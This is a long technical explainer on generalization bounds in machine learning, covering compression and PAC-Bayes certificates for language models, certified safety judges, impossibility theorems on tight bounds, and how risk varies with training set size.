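The total is about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the expected loss is at most 3.8, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 7. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to 1 in 45, and guessing gives 1 in 50,000. The bound is far from vacuous, but it isn't tight. Beating uniform guessing is also easy for text, because a program that used only the frequency of each token would do it.

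The improvement over the earlier token-level bound comes from accounting for how much the losses vary. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality allows for losses that swing between zero and the maximum, so it gives a bound proportional to √C, which is 1/3 in the example. If the losses vary little around predictable values, a sharper inequality gives a main term proportional to C, which is 1/9. Finzi and colleagues proved a version in which every quantity can be computed from the training data. It compares each token's loss with the average loss implied by the model's probabilities at that position.

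Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia suits this purpose because its developers published the training text and many intermediate versions of each model. For each model, they chose the version trained on closest to 20 tokens per weight and quantized it to 4 bits. The largest model didn't quantize properly, so they left it out.

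The bound improved with model size, much as the training loss did. The measured variation Σ fell roughly as 0.27 + 8337 × N^−0.54, so it stays above the 0.1 assumed in the worked example, though the difference adds less than 0.1 nats in that example. The quantization gap also fell. But the two largest terms depend only on C and V. At 4 bits per weight they add up to about 2.0 nats for every model in the family, so most of the bound on the gap didn't shrink.

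More training text per weight would reduce these terms. Many developers now train well past 20 tokens per weight, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per weight, the two terms would total about 0.3 nats at the same precision.

### How much information does a model absorb?

Counting 4 bits for every weight may greatly overstate how much information a model has learned, because the random starting weights add almost nothing to the model's description and training adds information gradually. Finzi and colleagues estimated the amount of information with prequential coding, which transmits a data set together with a model trained on it.

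The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the model's predictions, which takes few bits if the model predicted the text well. Both then train their models on that piece, so the models stay identical. They repeat this with each following piece, and at the end the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The total length of the messages is the area under the training loss curve.

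Most of those bits describe the text, not the model. To remove them, Finzi and colleagues subtracted the number of bits needed to encode the text with the finished model. The remainder is the area between the training curve and the final loss. Since the loss falls quickly at first and then levels off, this area grows more slowly than the text. A published scaling law implies growth proportional to D^0.63, so ten times as much text would put only about four times as much information into the model.

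For the Pythia models, the fitted estimate was 6 × 10⁵ × N^0.5, with a margin of 0.1 on the exponent. At one billion weights, that is about 19 bits per weight, so 4-bit quantization gives a much better bound. But the estimate per weight falls as models grow and eventually drops below 4 bits. Finzi and colleagues put the crossover at about 20 billion weights in their text and about 30 billion in a caption. Setting 6 × 10⁵ × √N equal to 4N gives about 22 billion, assuming the fit is in bits. The exact figure matters little because it lies beyond the largest Pythia model and is very sensitive to the exponent.

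The subtraction has a more basic problem. The finished model may not provide the shortest possible encoding of the text, so the subtracted number can be too large and the result too small to be an upper bound on the information in the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call the result a non-rigorous heuristic, because no one can rebuild the model from a file of that size.

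They replaced it with a valid code for a model trained as follows. A student model generates many candidate batches of text, using a random seed that the receiver also knows. A teacher model, which trains on real text, picks one candidate so that the picks are distributed like the teacher's own output. The student then trains on that batch. The receiver can regenerate the candidates, so the sender transmits only the index of the chosen one. This takes few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's.

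The length of the description then depends on how much the teacher had to correct the student, not on the number of weights. For compute-optimal models of up to about a billion weights, it was roughly one bit per weight, and this ratio fell as the models grew. With Σ at about 0.3, the formula of Finzi and colleagues limits the gap to about 0.7 nats at one bit per weight, compared with 2.1 at 4 bits. The new bounds were tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit quantization that does no harm to the model. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, because the description then grew faster than the training loss fell.

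The certificate covers the student, so a developer who wants one for an existing model has to train a student to imitate it. Qiu and colleagues also did not produce the file, because finding the right candidate can take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the message length. Computing the bound requires only the length, so they calculated how long the messages would be and showed that the actual length would be very close.

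### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Accuracy on a task is easier to certify than log loss, because it lies between 0 and 1 and the examples can be separate problems. It also matters more directly to users. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) certifies a language model trained on problems whose answers a program can check. During this training, the model writes several answers to each problem and receives a reward for the correct ones.

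The model's answers add a second source of randomness. The model draws each token at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model with a standard trick. Drawing a token according to its probability is equivalent to adding independent random noise, called Gumbel noise, to each token's score and picking the token with the highest result. If we draw all the noise before the model answers, the answer is a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the weights. Each problem together with its noise is then an ordinary independent example.

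Let A(h) be the expected accuracy of model h, and let L be the number of bits that describe what training changed. With *m* training problems and *n* answers to each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

A(h) ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √( (0.693 L + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

This is the compression bound stated as a lower bound on accuracy instead of an upper bound on error, with an additional factor for the random answers. When *n* is 64, that factor is 1.125.

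The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about 4 billion weights, but they were fixed in advance, so only the change counts toward L. Standard methods for small changes still produce descriptions that are much too long, so Zhu and colleagues worked in three stages:

1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a modest number of additional ones, known as an adapter.
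2. They trained a student with a far smaller adapter of 3,984 numbers. The student wrote answers, and the teacher evaluated every token in them.
3. They rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five levels and compressed the result.

The bound doesn't depend on how the adapter was found, so the teacher can be as complicated as necessary. Training the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning gave bounds that were 15% lower on average, because one reward per answer is a much weaker training signal than an evaluation of every token.

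Zhu and colleagues certified a separate student in each of four domains. To save computation they measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen training problems, which adds 2.2 points to the margin. Entering the sizes of their adapters into the formula, with δ = 0.05, gives these total margins:

| Domain | Training problems | Adapter size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 966 bytes | 10.9 points |
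| Programming | 504,885 | 428 bytes | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 464 bytes | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 998 bytes | 6.0 points |

These agree with the range of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. In every domain, the guaranteed accuracy was also 9 to 51 points higher than the base model's measured accuracy. So if the assumptions hold, the students learned something that applies to new problems and did not just memorize answers.

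The compressed student models kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy. In three of the domains they lost 6 to 11 points, about as much as the margin of the bound. A developer who deployed the teacher instead would have a more accurate model but no certificate from its training data.

The student models would not need a generalization bound if some problems were held out for testing. With 4,096 held-out problems and 64 answers to each, the margin of error is 2.4 points for a model of any size, including the teacher. Zhu and colleagues prove this result for new domains with labeled examples. Holding out 4,096 problems would have used less than 1% of the data in any of the four domains.

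The margin for database queries has the same weakness as the margin for a benchmark with grouped questions, since the 2.5 million questions concern only 16,583 databases. If the guarantee is meant to cover new databases, the formula gives a margin of about 46 points.

Zhu and colleagues state two limits. The guarantee holds only if the problems the model is used on come from the same distribution as the training problems, and the experiments stop at 4 billion weights, while some deployed models have hundreds of billions. No one has shown that such small adapters would preserve the accuracy of the larger models.

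### Certified safety judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, later certified five larger models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, that classify the output of other language models as safe or unsafe. Companies use such judges to block or flag harmful answers, and often need to adapt them to their own rules with few labeled examples.

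The adapters of Lamb and colleagues are even smaller than those of Zhu and colleagues. In the most compact version for a judge with 8 billion weights, each of the 32 layers has one adjustable number, stored in 2 bits. Earlier methods also stored a 16-bit scale for every layer. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for all the layers, which reduces the description from 576 bits to 80, or 10 bytes. Their method gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of model, data set and loss, and ordinary LoRA gave a vacuous bound in every one.

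On the largest data set, with about 300,000 labeled examples, the certified error rates ranged from 17% to 23%. A description of 80 bits adds less than one point to these rates, so they mostly come from mistakes the judges make. Compression contributed to these mistakes, raising the test error by 2.1 to 6.7 points over ordinary LoRA, mainly because the smaller adapters are less flexible.

The smallest data set has 792 examples. At that size, a judge with a training error of 10% and an 80-bit description would have an error bound of about 27%. Training on half the examples and testing on the other half would give a bound of about 13% if the test error was also 10%. Lamb and colleagues argue that labeled safety data are too scarce to hold out, and that test results give no information about why a judge generalizes. Both points are fair, but with this few examples the guarantee from the training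 data is much looser than the one from held-out data.

Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier loss, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual label of 0 or 1. This is useful when a company blocks an answer only if the judge's predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

Their bound requires the original judge to be independent of the examples used for certification, and Zhu and colleagues' bound requires the same of Qwen3.5. Outsiders can't easily check this, and both groups used public data sets, some of them several years older than the models. If a developer had already trained the base model on those examples, the description would omit part of what the model learned from them, and the proof would fail. Leaked benchmark questions cause the same problem, and using a very small adapter doesn't solve it.

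*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports bounds for a more limited change, training a classifier on top of the language model Gemma-4-E2B to recognize hate speech on Twitter.

### Prompts and sparse features

A developer can also adapt a model by rewriting its prompt, without changing any weights. The set of possible prompts is then the model class, and the developer needs a prior over prompts. A language model can serve as this prior because it assigns a probability to every text. In 2023, Victor Akinwande and colleagues used this idea to certify prompts for image classification. The certified error was often within a few percentage points of the test error, but they had thousands of examples.

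Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried it with a few hundred examples. They looked for prompts that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech in online comments. To raise the prior probability of suitable prompts, they began with a sentence that introduced a prompt for hate speech detection. After that sentence, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a probability of about 1 in 36 million, or only 25 bits.

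This prompt had a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. The bound was 46.8% at the 90% confidence level, barely better than a coin flip. That figure is doubtful because Madras and colleagues give the number of examples as 160 in one place and as 150 to 300 in another. Their formula gives 46.8% with about 254 examples, but 61% with 160.

The result illustrates how a longer description loosens a bound. A search for the lowest training error found a much longer prompt, which listed kinds of prejudice and was wrong on 8.7% of the training examples. The bound on its error was 163%. Its test error was 14.1%, slightly higher than the short prompt's, though the difference could be due to chance.

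*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) also certifies unmodified models, bounding the smoothed loss of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B on 32-token pieces of web text. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound adds the loss of a stand-in model that uses only selected features, the difference between the stand-in and the original, and a penalty for the number of possible selections.

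The bound was 14.9 bits per token for GPT-2, compared with 15.6 for guessing, and 13.6 for Gemma, compared with 18.0. The stand-in models' actual losses were 7.4 and 6.4 bits. These bounds on expected risk were computed from 70,000 held-out sequences, so they don't limit the gap between training loss and loss on new data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound for the same models. Its margin would be less than 0.1 bits.

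They prefer their own bound because it is supposed to explain generalization through sparse internal features. But the selection for GPT-2 contained 24,390 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, so it excluded almost none. The penalty of about 7 bits comes mostly from a rough formula for counting the selections. An exact count would reduce the penalty to about 1.5 bits and make the certificate look much better, though the model and its features would be the same.

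### Averages on the training distribution

A certificate for next-token loss doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. A model could have a low average loss on web text and still answer a particular question wrongly every time, because the few tokens that decide the answer hardly affect the average. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of generated text may be more relevant than the loss on natural text. Developers usually train a model further before release, and a bound for the first stage doesn't cover the resulting model.

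The certificates for task accuracy are closer to what users want, but each covers only one kind of problem, drawn from the same source as the training problems. Those for training that changes the weights cover models with up to 8 billion weights and require adapters of at most about a kilobyte. The prompt certificate covers a commercial model as its users receive it, but its bound is hardly better than guessing.

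## How tight can a bound for one training set be?

A formula for the gap can be exact, but only if it includes averages over the unknown distribution. A bound computed from the training set alone can come close to the true risk on some problems. For an overparameterized network, no such bound can be close for every learning method and every distribution, and knowing the learning method doesn't necessarily help.

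### An exact formula for one network

Kawaguchi and colleagues derive their exact formula for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. In such a network, each number in the input reaches the output along many paths. A path contributes the input number at its start, multiplied by all the weights along the way, but only if every unit on the path is active. The output is the sum of these contributions:

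f(x) = z(x) · w̄

w̄ lists the product of the weights along each path. z(x) lists the input number for each active path and zero for each inactive one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

The formula applies to the squared loss, (f(x) − y)², where y is the correct value. Multiplying out the square gives f(x)² − 2y f(x) + y². The gap is therefore the sum of three differences, each between an average over the distribution and an average over the training set. Here is an invented network with a single path and w̄ = 2:

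| Quantity | Training average | Distribution average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2² × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| yz | 2.0 | 2.1 | −2 × 2 × 0.1 = −0.4 |
| y² | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

The training risk is 0.1 and the expected risk is 0.5, so the gap is 0.4, as the last column adds up to.

For a network with many paths, Theorem 7 expresses the first two contributions through the length of the vector of path weights w̄, the size of the differences between the averages, and the angles between w̄ and the directions in which the averages differ. The gap can be small because the path weights are small, or because the training set resembles the distribution as measured through the active paths. It can also be small with very large weights if w̄ points in a direction where the averages agree. The contribution from y² depends only on the labels, so training can't change it.

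The exact formula holds even for a training set that isn't an i.i.d. sample, and it doesn't involve a model class. Unlike earlier bounds based on path weights, it doesn't need a weight limit set in advance for all data sets, and it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of layers.

But a developer knows only the first column of numbers in the table. They could estimate the second from held-out examples, but it would be simpler to average the network's loss on those examples without using the formula. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can write an equality by leaving the gap as it is. They value this equality because it identifies what makes a gap small.

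### Two-phase training

Kawaguchi and colleagues changed the training to get a bound with fewer unknowns. Normally, which paths are active depends on the weights, which depend on every training example. The values of z for different examples are therefore not independent, and the usual inequalities don't apply.

Their two-phase procedure first trains a network normally on a small part of the training set. It then freezes the rule that determines which paths are active and continues training only the path weights on all the data. The rest of the training set did not affect the frozen rule, so the values of z for those examples are independent. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was competitive with ordinary training even when the first phase used only 5% of the images. The procedure takes at most about twice as much computation.

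The resulting bound on the gap grows with the final path weights and shrinks as the number of remaining examples grows. It replaces the unknown averages with constants that limit how far a single example can lie from them, so computing the bound requires knowing or assuming those constants.

Another version of the bound, for error rates, counts a training image as correct only if the right label's score exceeds every other score by a margin ρ. For MNIST, with ten classes and 57,000 images left after the first phase, the bound's main term is about 0.86 × C/ρ, where C is a limit on the length of w̄ multiplied by a limit on the typical length of z. Two scores typically can't differ by more than 2C, so the term is at least about 43 percentage points for a network that meets the margin on nearly all images. The experiments measured the networks' accuracy, not the value of the bound.

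### Can a better proof make the bounds tight?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2020) tested more than a dozen published bounds and found none that was tight in every test. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum et al., 2023) asked whether better proofs could solve this problem. It calls a bound uniformly tight if the bound is close to the expected risk for every learning method and every distribution.

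To answer the question, they define estimability. A model class is estimable with accuracy ε if there is a rule E such that

P[ |E(f_S, S) − R(f_S)| < ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

for every learning method and every distribution that some function in the class labels perfectly. The rule receives the trained model and the training set and nothing else. A uniformly tight bound would itself be such a rule. Conversely, adding ε to an accurate estimate would give a uniformly tight bound.

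Their Theorem 2 shows that no such rule exists for a class with a large VC dimension *d* if the number of training examples *n* is at most d/2. Each rule is off by at least about (d − n)/(4d) in roughly half of the cases the theorem covers. At n = d/2, that is 12.5 percentage points.

The proof compares two learners. In the earlier example, a network can fit any labeling of 100,000 images, coin flips fix the true labels, and the training set is 50,000 draws. A lucky learner happens to favor the true labeling and always outputs it, because it fits every training set, so its expected risk is zero. A guessing learner picks at random among all the labelings that fit the training set, and its expected risk is about 30%, as before.

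No rule can tell these learners apart. Given the training set, every labeling that fits is equally likely to be the true one, so the lucky learner's output has the same distribution as the guessing learner's. Reporting 0% is wrong for the guessing learner, reporting 30% is wrong for the lucky one, and reporting 15% is off by about 15 points for both. The theorem's figure of 12.5 points is lower because it allows for a training set without repeated images.

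The lucky learner is somewhat realistic, because people who design a network for a task hope that it will favor the right answer. A bound that doesn't depend on the learning method can't take into account whether they succeed.

Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with margin bounds, which are small only if the training points lie far from the boundary between the classes. Suppose the points are spread evenly over a sphere, a flat cut through its center determines their labels, and the learner outputs that cut whenever the cut fits the training data. The learner never makes a mistake, so the gap is zero. But some training points will lie close to the cut, so the bound is large.

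In their view, Theorem 2 also covers VC and Rademacher bounds, bounds based on the size of the weights, PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, and some compression bounds. The formulas for all of these use only the model class, the trained model and the training set.

"Half of the cases" counts every labeling equally. Nearly all labelings of 100,000 photographs look random, and no practitioner works with those. Gastpar and colleagues call the setting simple and point out that the images could come from MNIST or CIFAR-10. But the theorem assumes nothing about how the labels relate to the images, and learning depends on that relation. Like other results about a whole set of problems, the theorem doesn't imply that a bound is loose for any particular problem.

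### A known learning method

Developers know how they trained their networks, which can help a great deal in estimating expected risk. For example, if a program always answers "cat", its training error is an excellent estimate of its expected risk. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also consider rules that receive a full description of the learning method. Their Theorem 3 shows that, in the settings it covers, if a method learns a suitable set of functions well, no rule can accurately estimate its expected risk for all distributions.

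Parity functions show why. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits at a fixed set of positions in a string are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. For strings of 10 bits, there are 1,024 parity functions, and the class has VC dimension 10.

Suppose a learner receives these five examples:

| First five bits | Last five bits | Label |
|---|---|---|
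| 10000 | 10010 | 1 |
| 01000 | 00101 | 0 |
| 00100 | 01100 | 1 |
| 00010 | 10001 | 0 |
| 00001 | 00110 | 0 |

The learner always prefers a parity of the first five bits. Here the examples' first five bits are linearly independent (no example's bits are the sum, modulo 2, of some of the others'), so exactly one parity of those bits fits, the parity of bits 1 and 3. If that is the true function, the expected risk is zero.

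But the parity of bits 3, 4 and 6 also fits all five examples. If that is the true function, the learner still outputs the parity of bits 1 and 3, which is wrong on half of all new strings. The training set, the learning method and the trained model are the same in both cases, so any rule has to give the same number for both. The best number is 25%, which is off by 25 points either way.

If all 1,024 parities were equally likely, a rule that always reported 50% error would be right 31 times out of 32, because only one of the 32 parities that fit these examples uses just the first five bits. The problem is hardest when the learner's preference is right about half the time. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be one of the 32 parities of the first five bits or one of the 32 that also include bit 6. With five random strings, the first five bits are linearly independent about 30% of the time.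 Exactly one parity from each group then fits, so the learner's error is equally likely to be 0 or 50%, and any rule is off by at least 25 points in at least half of these cases, or about 15% of all cases.

This agrees with Theorem 5, which gives at least 14% for any learner with a preference of this kind. The lower bound rises to 32% for learners that don't use randomness and have at least six examples, because other training sets are ambiguous too. With 11 possible labels and sums modulo 11 in place of parities, every rule is off by at least 45 points more than 40% of the time, so choosing between the two possible risks by coin flip would do almost as well.

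A bound valid at the 95% level must be at least 50% on most of the ambiguous training sets, because it has to hold when the truth includes bit 6. When the truth doesn't include bit 6, the bound is 50 points too high.

The trade-off is clearer with longer strings, such as 20 examples of 1,000 random bits each. An ambitious learner prefers the roughly one million parities of the first 20 bits. If the first 20 bits of the examples are linearly independent, one of these parities will fit the examples whatever the true parity is, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the learner is right. A modest learner prefers the 32 parities of the first five bits and picks a random parity that fits if none of those do. If the true parity is not among the 32, the chance that any of them fits all 20 examples is at most 1 in 32,768. For this learner, a rule that reports 0% error when a preferred parity fits and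 50% otherwise will almost always be right. The modest learner can learn far fewer functions, but its success is easy to verify.

Gastpar and colleagues argue that these results are relevant to at least some neural networks, because networks can represent parities and some specially designed networks can learn a suitable set of parities by stochastic gradient descent. Parities are an extreme case, though, because adding one bit to a parity changes half of its outputs. Two image classifiers that agree on 50,000 photographs may well agree on most others.

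### Assumptions about the distribution

Someone who knows that the true parity uses only the first five bits can correctly report a risk of zero. For models that fit their training data exactly, called interpolating models, *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* proves a bound that is perfectly tight even when the model class is overparameterized. But the bound depends on the data distribution, so, like the exact gap formula, it is more useful for explaining a small gap than for certifying one.

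The training set can't supply the missing assumption. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with functions whose inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. In the training data, 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, that every number goes to itself, fits these data and sends 0 to 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19, fits equally well and sends 0 to 9. Each function belongs to a class of only 361 functions, so class size doesn't favor either. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because inferring the next problem from earlier ones is also a learning problem.

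### Held-out examples

Neither theorem applies to a rule that can also use held-out examples. In the ten-bit case, if the true label is the parity of bits 3, 4 and 6, the learner has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten held-out examples correctly. Ten held-out examples therefore almost always distinguish a risk of 0% from one of 50%.

Adding training examples doesn't have the same effect if the learner uses them to choose among more functions. With 20 examples, that learner is no easier to check than the first learner is with five.

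Gastpar and colleagues exclude held-out data on purpose, because they want a bound that predicts a method's behavior and helps people design new ones.

### Learning methods with tight bounds

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows, as its main positive result, that a learning method has a tight bound if it is "sufficiently loss-stable" on the distributions in question. This means that removing several training examples hardly changes the method's loss.

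Stability lets the developer estimate the original network's expected risk by removing some examples, retraining, and testing the new network on the removed examples. The test estimates the new network's expected risk, and stability implies that the original network's risk is similar. The parity learner is not stable. Without the first example in the table, the parity of bit 3 alone fits the remaining examples as well as the parity of bits 1 and 3, and the two parities disagree on half of all strings.

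The follow-up also generalizes the parity example. Suppose a learner prefers a set of about 2ⁿ functions, where *n* is the number of training examples, and any two of these functions agree on close to half of all inputs. Then, for some collection of distributions, every estimate of the risk is off by nearly 25 percentage points or more at least 16% of the time.

Another theorem covers any class with a large enough VC dimension *d*, but only for training sets of at most √d/10 examples. For the theorem to apply to 50,000 examples, *d* would have to be at least 250 billion, far more than the number of weights in an ordinary image classifier. Gastpar and colleagues list training set sizes between √d and *d* as an open question.

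Gastpar and colleagues also relate whether a tight bound exists to the conditional variance of the method's loss, given the training set. If the training set nearly determines the risk, a good estimate exists. In the parity example, however, the risk is still equally likely to be 0% or 50% once the training set is known, which gives a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

A tight bound can exist even if nothing is learnable. When every label is a fair coin flip, an error estimate of 50% is always right. Gastpar and colleagues stress that whether a method can learn is a separate question from whether a tight bound exists.

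Proving stability for a real network is difficult. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* points out that uniform stability is usually intractable to calculate for deep networks. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which networks that fit their training data with the smallest possible weights are stable, but ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find such a network.

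### Why some bounds are still informative

The impossibility theorems only rule out a bound that is close to the true risk in every case, so they are consistent with the non-vacuous bounds that researchers have computed for real networks.

The modest learner with 20 examples shows how both can be true. Its model class, all parities of 1,000 bits, is heavily overparameterized. Before seeing the data, a developer can give each of the 32 preferred parities a weight of 1/32. If one of them fits all the examples, the sharper Occam bound limits its expected risk, with 95% confidence, to (ln 32 + ln 20)/20, or about 32%, well below the 50% risk of guessing. If the true parity is not one of the 32, the bound will still be valid but almost certainly useless.

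Gastpar and colleagues interpret Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST bound in the same way. In their view, its tightness depends on an unstated assumption, for example that training on MNIST usually ends in a flat region not too far from the starting weights. A flat region is one where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. If the assumption failed for another data set, the bound would still be valid but could be very loose, even for an accurate network.

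### Other readings

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of their theorems is debatable. Critics could argue that their definition of overparameterized doesn't fit the cases that matter. Under that definition, a setting is overparameterized if no learning method does well across a whole collection of distributions, so a practitioner can learn little from it about their own distribution. Critics could also deny that particular published bounds are independent of the learning method, or doubt that uniform tightness is worth having. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized models state the distributions or learning methods for which it is meant to be tight.

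Other researchers are more optimistic. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points to recent bounds that tighten as the number of parameters grows. It also notes that large language models are often not overparameterized. Whether Theorem 2 covers these models depends partly on what counts as an example, since a model can have fewer weights than training tokens but far more than training documents. Ebtekar and colleagues cite results on both sides and consider it unclear whether guarantees against overfitting apply to practical networks.

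The doubt about uniform tightness is persuasive for a developer who wants a guarantee for one network. The developer can compute the bound and see whether it is low enough. A low bound is always tight, because the expected risk must lie between zero and the bound. A bound of 1.5%, for example, can exceed the expected risk by at most 1.5 percentage points. With a bound of 50%, the network may be useless or excellent, and in a case like the parity example, the developer can't tell which from the training set.

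## Does the gap shrink to zero as data grow?

For a classifier of fixed size and i.i.d. examples, the gap shrinks to zero as data grow. However, the theorem that proves this may guarantee nothing useful until there are billions of examples, and even a gap of zero doesn't imply a low expected risk. Developers also tend to enlarge their networks when they get more data, so the theorem's assumption of a fixed model class rarely holds in practice.

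### The classical theorem

The classical result is for binary classification. The worst gap of a model class is the largest difference, in either direction, between the training risk and the expected risk of any function in the class. If the class has a finite VC dimension *d*, the worst gap goes to zero for every distribution as the training set grows, and a single bound that also goes to zero holds for all distributions. If *d* is infinite, no such bound exists.

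*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) uses the standard form of the bound on the gap, which falls roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many examples.

An infinite *d* rules out a formula because, for every *n*, the class can fit any labeling of some set of 2*n* inputs. If coin flips determine the labels on that set, the gap is about 30 points, as in the earlier example with 100,000 images and 50,000 draws. More examples would reduce the gap on that set, but a larger set would then produce the same gap.

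The promise for a finite *d* can be true and very remote. For a network with one million 32-bit weights, the finite-class bound gives these limits at 95% confidence:

| Training examples | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | about 1,490 points |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet) | 294 points |
| 44 million | 50 points |
| 1.1 billion | 10 points |
| 111 billion | 1 point |

Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points requires more than 800 times as many images as ImageNet contains. With that many images, the guarantee would hold even for random labels. If there were ten classes, every function would then have an expected risk of 90%, and the training error would have to be at least 80% because a million weights can't store that many random labels. In that case the gap shrinks because the training risk rises toward the expected risk, although the network has learned nothing.

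### Rates for one fixed distribution

The worst distribution in the classical theorem can differ for each *n*, but a developer who collects more photographs usually keeps drawing from the same source. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) therefore fixes the distribution before letting *n* grow. It studies the expected risk of the best possible learning method, assuming that the class contains functions whose risk is zero or arbitrarily close to it. If a method makes no training errors, its expected risk is also the gap.

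For nontrivial classes, the risk can fall to zero in only three ways: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly.

A finite list of functions gives the exponential rate. Suppose the list has 1,000 functions, one is perfect, and the others each err on at least 5% of examples. The chance that any imperfect function labels all *n* training examples correctly is at most 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ. This bound is 3.5% for 200 examples and about one in a million for 400.

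Risk falls at the 1/n rate for cut points on a line, where each function outputs "yes" to the right of some point and "no" to the left. The training data only narrow the true point down to the space between two neighboring examples. Risk falls most slowly for the class of all functions. Some method's risk goes to zero for every distribution, but for any proposed rate, there is a distribution for which the risk exceeds that rate at infinitely many training set sizes.

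VC dimension doesn't determine which outcome applies. In one example, the inputs are divided into groups of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each function answers "yes" to some inputs from a single group and "no" to everything else. The class can label a group of any size in every way, so its VC dimension is infinite and no single bound that shrinks to zero holds for every distribution. But once one "yes" example appears, its group is known and only finitely many functions remain, so the best rate for each fixed distribution is exponential.

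Bousquet and colleagues find the exact boundaries between the three outcomes by imagining a questioner who asks for the labels of inputs one at a time, choosing each input after hearing the earlier answers. If the questions can continue forever with both answers always possible, an exponential rate is impossible. If the questioner can ask about one more input in each round than in the last, and every combination of answers always remains possible, the rate can be arbitrarily slow. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three outcomes to problems with any fixed number of labels.

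These results explain why real learning curves can fall much faster than √(d/n) or d/n suggests. A developer can't use them to predict when the fall will begin, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution. The network with a million weights belongs to a finite class, so an exponential rate applies if some setting of its weights is perfect. But with the same 5% assumption as above, the bound on the chance of choosing an imperfect function drops below 100% only after about 430 million examples.

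The rates also depend on using carefully designed methods. Bousquet and colleagues show that in some classes with an exponential rate, a method that merely fits the training data can learn arbitrarily slowly. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a fast rate for a network trained by stochastic gradient descent.

### More data can raise the risk

The risk can sometimes rise as *n* grows, even under a limit that falls with *n*. In linear regression, for example, the error on new data often rises as the number of training examples approaches the number of weights. With far fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the training data, and the method can choose one with small weights. When the numbers are nearly equal, the method has little choice, and fitting the noise in the labels can require very large weights. With many more examples, the noise averages out. *More Data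 Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) calls this sample-wise double descent, because the error falls, rises and falls again as the sample grows. Researchers had already observed the peak in the 1990s.

Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, show that the risk can rise even when the model is tiny compared with the training set. One of their examples has a single weight *w*, which multiplies the input, and uses the squared loss. There are only two possible examples:

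- a common one, with input 0.1 and correct value 1
- a rare one, with input 1 and correct value 1, which makes up one in 100,000 draws

If the training set contains only common examples, *w* is 10. The model then predicts the common example perfectly but predicts 10 instead of 1 for the rare one, a squared error of 81. The expected risk is 81/100,000, or 0.00081.

Now suppose that one of 99 training examples is rare. The best compromise is a weight of about 5.45, which gives a loss of 0.21 on the common example. This happens in only about one training set in a thousand, but it adds about 0.0002 to the average risk. The average over all training sets works out as follows:

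| Training examples | Average expected risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00082 |
| 99 | 0.00101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00088 |
| No limit | 0.00081 |

The risk rises by about 24% as the training set grows from 1 to 99 examples, because a larger set is more likely to include the rare example, and it takes about a hundred common examples to outweigh it.

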